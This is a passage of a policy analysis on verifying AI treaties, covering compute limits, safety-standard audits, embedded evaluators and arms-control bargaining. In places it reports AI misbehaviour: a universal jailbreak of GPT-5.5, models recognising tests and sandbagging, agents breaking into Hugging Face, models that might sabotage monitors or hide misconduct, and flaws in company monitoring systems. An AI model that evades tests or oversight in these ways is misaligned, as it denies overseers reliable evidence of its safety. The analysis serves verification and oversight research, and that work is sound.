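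Another Epoch AI figure, 13-fold a year, measures how fast the price of running a model to reach a given test score is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of scoring 75% on one science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Cheaper chips and competition between companies can lower this price without changing how much compute training takes, so a treaty body can't use the figure to decide how fast to lower its limit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both effects, which leaves an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

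### Would a limit slow its own erosion?

Even a limit that never changes would delay AI progress. Developers have increased the compute used for leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is fifteenfold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes 1.7 years. A developer already at the limit has only the threefold improvement, so the same gain takes 4.2 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the limit causes a much shorter delay, and the gain takes 2 years instead of 1.2.

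The delay could be longer if algorithms improve partly because training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and finding a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

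*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need to train large models to develop some innovations. They could presumably keep developing ideas that they can test in small runs.

### Later training and longer running times

In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much and measuring every later adjustment seemed impractical. This advice is now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A limit set between the amounts of compute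 used to train the two models would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

Using more compute to answer a question can also substitute for training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The gains level off, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its usual running compute.

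Barnett notes that if dangerous results required running models with a huge amount of compute, they might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. But a training limit doesn't restrict how long those data centres can run models. Inspectors would need to know which models were running, how much compute each task received and perhaps what the task was, which would expose customers' private business. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict running models. Fifteen use technology that companies already sell or operate, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat.

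### Copying a stronger model's outputs

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so distillation could weaken a limit faster than their sixfold figure implies.

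Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist. If every country adopted a limit before anyone had trained a dangerous model, there would be no dangerous model to copy. If one already existed, a developer could train a similar model on its outputs, using much less compute than the limit allows.

Aguirre's rule, which adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, would close this gap in principle. To apply it, inspectors would need to know where the training data came from, and they can rarely tell from a page of text which model wrote it. Logs of who used the large model, and how much, would help if the model's owner kept them and agreed to share them. Read strictly, the rule might also apply to developers who trained on ordinary web pages that included a chatbot's writing.

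### Training spread over distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips with nobody in overall charge. No project has fully achieved this yet.

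Newer methods reduce communication between sites by up to 500-fold. Startups have used them to train models with about 10 billion weights across chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, and it isn't clear how much of the gap will close.

Neither kind of training reduces the total compute needed, so a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is as meaningful as before. But an agreement usually exempts small clusters, and a large run could be split among them. Barnett considers limiting the memory of exempt clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might evade that last check. Kryś and colleagues add that cloud companies would have to share information to notice a customer spreading a run across several of them. Inspectors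 would then need records of traffic and customers as well as chips.

### Consumer chips

Most proposals regulate specialised AI chips but not the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude from their analysis. But volunteers have pooled many of these cards before. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 at its peak and was the first to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take just under four months. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is very different work, so a similar network would train a model far more slowly than that speed suggests.

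A single card is no threat at present. A card with a tenth of an H100's speed, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take it almost 8,000 years. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the card could train an equally capable model within a year after about eight years of progress, or after about four years with a tenfold annual fall. These estimates ignore the card's small memory, which makes training harder, and improvements in cards, which make it easier.

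People can run capable models on consumer graphics cards much sooner than they can train them there. The best open models that fit on one consumer card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Governments couldn't realistically inspect every gaming computer, and a government might keep its own promises but still be unable to stop its citizens from training dangerous models. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer card were enough to train such a model.

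### A lower limit means more places to watch

Lowering a limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP cuts the power needed for a 29-day run from about 10 megawatts to 1, which makes the site much harder to recognise from outside. It also increases the number of sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres exceed 1 megawatt. The lower figure is the upper estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts.

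Checking declared chips becomes harder too, since a tenfold lower limit means ten times as many chip inspections under Shavit's scheme.

More organisations could also afford to break the agreement. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about ten million today. AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would cost about half a million dollars in two years. Governments that only had to watch a few large companies would then also have to watch universities and small firms.

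Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden sites becomes unmanageable first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres could still work, but would be more expensive.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

An agreement could schedule regular reductions in the limit so that the parties didn't have to renegotiate each one, but someone would still have to choose the rate. Suppose the limit and the compute needed for a dangerous capability both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit falls threefold a year while the compute needed falls tenfold. After two years the limit is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the capability takes only 10²³. If the limit instead falls tenfold a year and the compute needed falls threefold, the agreement ends up banning runs about one-eleventh the size of the dangerous one.

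Inspectors would need the training compute and test results of new models, including unreleased ones, to keep correcting the rate. They might also need to see the algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A lower limit also wouldn't remove models that developers had already trained legally.

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a limit, and a schedule that can only lower it would leave no room for them. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, society may get better at defending itself, and cheaper compute may bring many small developers under rules meant for large ones.

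### Separate caps for later training

The draft treaty addresses the GPT-5 problem by capping further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capability, however little compute they take. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and setting a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of compute when they run.

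For any of these rules, inspectors need a model's full history. They have to confirm which weights a run started from and add up the compute used in all later training, including the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. A hundred H100s can do 10²³ FLOP in 29 days, so enforcing the cap would also require monitoring very small sites. The licence in *A Narrow Path* would need capability tests before and after each change.

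### Limits on research

Restricting research into better algorithms and distributed training would address the cause of the erosion. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would need some such restriction, but would like it to be narrow enough to allow research on AI for safe, specialised purposes.

Inspectors would need very different evidence to verify a limit on AI research. They could follow where leading researchers work, interview them regularly and examine laboratories' experiments. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse inspections, and a state may not let foreigners into its classified laboratories even if it has nothing to hide. Companies and smaller groups still publish their work on distributed training, and nobody can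 withdraw a published method.

Tracking people will reveal less as AI does more of the research. On OpenAI's Codex coding project, the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI interprets this rise as a sign of help from AI. Inspectors may eventually have to monitor what AI systems are working on, which would mean reading some of a company's most confidential work.

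### Compute as a first filter

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction tends to increase capability, and greater capability tends to increase risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise.

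They defend compute as a first filter partly because it is easy to estimate and check, and spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. A model above the compute threshold is then examined more closely, and capability thresholds determine which precautions its developer must take. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model as risky without relying on the compute threshold.

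This is a good defence of a duty to declare large runs, but a much weaker defence of a ban. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone generally shouldn't determine the final restrictions, but it would under a treaty that prohibits every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Supporters of a ban can reply that a capability threshold may detect a dangerous model only after it exists. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

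Testing saved copies during training would reduce this problem, but inspectors would need access to the unfinished model and confidence that the tests bring out its full abilities. They would also have to confirm that the developer went on to train and use the same model.

A compute threshold used as a first filter can also stay useful for a while as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If a duty to declare starts at a tenth of what such a model needs today, the threshold stays below the danger level for about two years if that need falls threefold a year, and for about seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. Starting at a hundredth doubles both periods. The lower threshold would require more declarations and tests, whereas a ban set that low would stop a great deal of harmless work.

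## How could compliance with a shared safety standard be checked?

A compute threshold can single out a model for closer examination, but somebody then has to judge whether its developer met the safety standard. Inspectors who disagree about the size of a training run can recalculate the FLOP, but no similar calculation can settle whether a company tested a model "adequately". Even developers can't directly verify many properties of their own models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too unreliable to convince another party. But it thinks it is already possible, or soon will be, to check whether a developer followed an agreed protocol for tests and safeguards.

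An agreement on standards therefore needs claims that an outsider can find true or false.

### From a vague rule to a checkable claim

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, rated it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The public version had safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests, but AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round such safeguards in general. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they knew of. AISI couldn't verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

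Suppose an agreement had required "adequate safeguards against misuse". OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it complied, since it had invited testers and fixed what they found, and its critics could just as reasonably have argued that it didn't, since no independent body had checked the fix. A more useful version of the rule might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
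| Vague rule | Safeguards against misuse must be adequate |
| Checkable claim | Three outside teams each spent 40 hours attacking the version for release, and none found a universal jailbreak |
| Evidence | Transcripts of every attack, a record of hours worked, and a hash of the weights, filters and settings |
| Checker | A body that the developer neither pays nor chooses |
| Failure | A team succeeds, a team gets less than 40 hours, the developer withholds evidence, or the released version has a different hash |

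GPT-5.5 would have failed this test after six hours, and the repaired version would have counted as untested until the teams had attacked it too. Any dispute over whether 40 hours is enough would happen while the parties were drafting the agreement. If each team had a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak that existed, three independent teams would all miss it about 6% of the time. Teams that know the same tricks aren't independent, so the real figure would be higher. Withholding evidence has to count as a failure, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do it.

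The checkable rule is narrower than the vague one. For example, it doesn't cover a thief who steals the weights and runs the model without safeguards, so a real standard would need many such rules.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has done something similar with a broad question about OpenAI's models: could they covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would the safeguards notice? It split this into four claims, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

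- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

One log of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming the claim requires a complete set of logs. Whether the claim about strong tests is true still depends on how "strong" is defined.

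Even when the claims are precise, inspectors have to establish that the company followed the procedure, that the test measured the risk, and that the model now running is the one that passed. Confirming one of these provides very little evidence for the other two.

### Did the company follow the procedure?

Checking compliance with a shared safety standard resembles an ordinary audit. A company could deposit a hash of its test plan before testing starts and hashes of its logs as it produces them, much as operators would for training transcripts. If it later dropped an embarrassing result or changed the pass mark, its records would no longer match the hashes. Interviews with staff can uncover tests that nobody recorded.

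Most of the practical experience comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and it didn't expect its methods to work if a developer tried to game the review.

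Reviewers also have to make sure that the published document is the one they reviewed. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR promised another review if the public text changed enough to affect its opinion.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of a later Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic may have carried out the survey as planned, so an audit that checked only procedure could have passed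 it.

Incomplete records are harder to deal with than bad arguments. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could see that something was missing, but a well-forged record would have had no visible gaps.

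The investigators also had too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that the study was complete. The criticism is fair, but people reading for six days would have covered very little of the material.

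### Did the test measure the risk?

A company can follow its plan exactly and still learn little about the danger. If a second team repeats the test and gets the same score, the original result probably wasn't a fluke or a fabrication, but both teams may be measuring the wrong thing. The second team's check is more informative when the team designs its own test.

Outsiders who tested AI companies' monitoring systems have found problems quickly. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A company could have missed all of these vulnerabilities even if it had tested its monitors honestly.

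Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and questioned it as a user would. Such a test would understate what a model can do when it works for hours with software tools. A treaty that listed particular tests would need a way to replace them, and a state would have a reason to object to a new test that its models were about to fail.

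Even honest evaluators can struggle to settle on a single measure of a model's performance. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a set of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. Despite this good access, METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it processed the results. If a treaty had set its threshold within the range of possible measurements, two honest evaluators could have disagreed about whether the model was legal.

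Comparing a new model with earlier ones is easier than measuring its safety on its own, because inspectors don't have to agree on an absolute measure. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. But each new model could be slightly less safe than the last, by too little for the test to detect, and these differences could add up to a large one.

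### Is the running model the one that passed?

The GPT-5.5 dispute was partly about the difference between the version AISI had broken and the one OpenAI released. A similar problem arose earlier, when the group that became METR tested an early version of GPT-4. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody could reliably judge the launched model until the testers had used the final version. The testers also wanted to train it further, since a model may have abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

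Scher and Thiergart propose what amounts to a certified evaluation. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to answer them. The evaluation would work roughly as follows:

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions into a chip that runs only the approved program.
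3. The chip releases the score and a signed hash of the weights.
4. Inspectors later compare this hash with one from the chips that serve the public.

Neither side learns anything else about the other's secrets. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already provides some of this protection. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the method to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state. The UN board shares this doubt. Inspectors would again have to trust the chip's maker.

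A matching hash of the weights isn't enough if the system's safety also depends on other parts, such as a chatbot's filters, standing instructions and connections to other software. OpenAI could have changed GPT-5.5's filters without changing its weights, so the hash would have to cover all of these parts. Companies change them often. If every change required three teams to spend 40 hours each, a company that updated its filters weekly would need 120 hours of testing a week, so an agreement would have to define which changes are too small to need testing.

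Inspectors could also sample the answers that customers receive and use a method like DiFR to check that the tested weights produced them. This would catch a company that swapped in another model, but not one that turned off a filter.

None of these methods would reveal a model that the company never submitted. It could submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one for its own research. Inspectors would need to know about every copy of every model, which Scher and Thiergart think is difficult. They suggest securing a model's weights so they can't leave a particular data centre, then monitoring the site closely. Checks on a safety standard would therefore still depend on tracking chips.

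### Models that recognise tests

A test is less useful if the model behaves differently when it is being watched. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tested a training method meant to stop models from deceiving people. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about 30-fold, but that the models often recognised that they were being tested. This made it hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

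Evaluators now check directly whether a model recognises a test as a test (evaluation awareness) and whether it deliberately does worse than it could (sandbagging). Apollo Research looked for both when it assessed Meta's model Muse Spark in May 2026.

In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. It argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe these systems as carefully as any other equipment their security depends on.

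Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's model is dangerous, and a test would detect the danger 90% of the time and never flag a safe model. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves safely. The test would detect only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 12%. If a dangerous model always recognised the test, the chance would stay at 20% after a pass.

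Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. American and Chinese evaluators could run the same test independently, agree on the result and both be wrong, even if neither government had cheated. A dishonest developer could also train its model to recognise tests, much as Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests.

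A treaty that relied on tests should therefore give more weight to a failure than to a pass. A failure is strong evidence of danger, at least when evaluators can repeat it, but a pass is weak evidence of safety and shouldn't be enough by itself to permit something that would be catastrophic if the test were wrong. Evaluators could look for hidden changes in behaviour by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. They could also study logs of real work, which a model has less reason to take for a test. But evaluators would have to know what to compare, and the logs would be misleading if the model had covered up its misbehaviour.

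Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Such evidence includes the amount of compute used, the security of the weights, and records of what the training rewarded. Evaluators need to be inside the company during training to examine it.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models and training methods were aligned, meaning whether the resulting systems do what their developers intend. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the permissions that the company's own risk assessors have, according to The Indian Express.

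Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so examiners need to be inside to notice dangerous ones in time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't choose its supervisors or dismiss them, whereas AI evaluators have to negotiate for access, which the company can decline to renew.

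Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Six companies then signed the White House accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the companies' controls, but the accord doesn't set terms of access.

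Since 15 October, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

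On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Staff or length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Some information off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological section of a risk report | Not given | Needs approval to publish |
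| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Six people, four months | OpenAI approves which staff it interviews |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers one run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, seen through the model's inner workings | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

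The projects at OpenAI are worthwhile, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

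A more serious objection, from Mowshowitz, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. The arrangement at Anthropic is therefore much closer to what an agreement would need to verify a shared standard.

### How independent are they?

Companies choose who evaluates them and control the access that evaluators need, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. METR and Redwood were unusually candid about this after the Hugging Face investigation. They stood by their findings and praised OpenAI's eventual access, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report.

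The other main dispute is over control of publication. According to people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, although both had endorsed evaluators' independence the month before. Anthropic said this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, however, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams. METR can publish without permission under its later arrangement with Anthropic, which is an improvement.

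Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. This warns readers, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between parties to an agreement, because a company that is complying might also refuse, to protect trade secrets.

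Checking compliance also requires employees who are willing to talk to evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He fears that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to evaluators.

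In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. Large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners. The examiners also rotate, which makes it harder for a bank to win them over.

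A public body or a pooled fund could pay for evaluators and assign them to companies, on contracts that the companies can't end early. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five proposed principles for legislation. A law could give these evaluators some of the security that bank supervisors have.

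Evaluators who worked at several companies could also tell whether rivals were applying a standard in the same way. But companies fear that these evaluators would carry secrets between them, and Reuters reports discussions about barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, METR isolates its team so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This protects secrets but makes it harder to draw the comparisons between companies that would help verify a shared standard.

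### Access and secrecy compared with counting compute

Counting a company's chips reveals its computing capacity, which is sensitive information, but little about how it builds its models. Finding out what the chips computed requires more access, though a trusted cluster could in principle keep the details secret.

Secrets are much harder to protect when inspectors are checking a safety standard. Reuters' sources say that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can be the same information companies regard as crucial intellectual property. A record of what a training run rewarded may show whether it encouraged deception, but it would also help a competitor copy the method. A list of successful jailbreaks is useful evidence for an inspector, but criminals could use it too.

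Evaluators who hold such material become targets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes approved devices, restrictions on which programs staff can run, and controls that let researchers see only the models they have permission to study. This year, attackers still stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

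Checking standards may still take fewer people than enforcing a low compute limit. Shavit's scheme would need about 1,500 inspectors for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the work grows with the number of chips. Work on a safety standard grows with the number of developers and how often they change their models. Under generous assumptions of 20 developers with 30 embedded evaluators each, the total would be 600. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, Shavit's scheme would need only two inspectors, far fewer than any plausible team of evaluators.

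Between rival states, secrecy is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from METR, an American nonprofit under a binding agreement, and it would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less. A certified evaluation would be easier to accept because it reveals little more than a score. But models are most likely to recognise this kind of check as a test, and it can't show what happened during training.

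## Do intrusive inspections make agreements less likely?

A government may want a compute limit and still refuse the inspections that would make it credible, because inspectors could learn things that would help a rival in a later conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states won't reach an agreement, even if it would benefit both.

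### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may build new weapons and state A may monitor B. In each period the two divide something worth 1, and they value the next period δ times as much as the current one, so all periods together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ). An attempt to arm costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. In a closed deal, τ depends only on A's own satellites and spies, while in an open deal B also admits inspectors, which raises τ.

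B complies only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. N is B's expected payoff once it has new weapons, and P is B's payoff when A punishes it. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. This transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ.

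An open deal also has to meet a security requirement:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

W is A's payoff from a conflict after its inspectors have seen inside B. V is B's payoff if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The deal has to be worth enough for A to prefer it to exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and for B to prefer it to shutting them out. W rises as the inspectors see more, so this requirement sets a maximum for τ.

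This example uses invented numbers. Let δ = 0.9, so A and B have 10 to divide. Without a deal, they enter an arms race worth 6 to A and 2 to B, so S is 2. Let N = 8, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1. If inspections had no effect on the arms race, A would need a 43% chance of detecting a failed attempt. Under the security requirement, W can rise from 6 to about 6.9. Now suppose that A's own spying detects 20% of failed attempts, and that inspections weaken B's position in a conflict by as much as they strengthen A's.

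| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to A in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Detection needed to deter B | 46% | 66% |
| Most detection that B can safely allow | 100% | 43% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

The detection needed is above 43% in both columns because inspections strengthen A, so A insists on a larger share and less is left to reward B.

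Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could admit more inspectors until A was satisfied. But they assume that B can't get far before A reacts. In the example, once λ is above about 35%, even certain detection doesn't deter B. They also assume that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. When both states can arm, the trade-off has to be mild enough for each of them, so one state with too much to hide is enough to prevent a deal.

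### Iraq, battleships and missile silos

Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but never let inspectors see enough to prove it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared what else the inspectors would find. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or that office.

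American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. Shavit's rule for data centres carries the same risk, because an operator that won't explain a snapshot counts as guilty. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and clean inspections might not have satisfied an American government that wanted Saddam gone.

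The period between the world wars offers a better comparison, because the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. They limited large warships in the Washington and London treaties without any inspections, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, where civilians and commercial aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers. Inspections could have solved this problem, and the Allies believed they had worked in defeated Germany. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that inspections would reveal the defences of the Philippines to Japan.

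Britain was hiding weakness. A state might likewise resist an inventory of its AI chips, even if it had broken no rule, because they were scarcer or less reliable than its rival believed.

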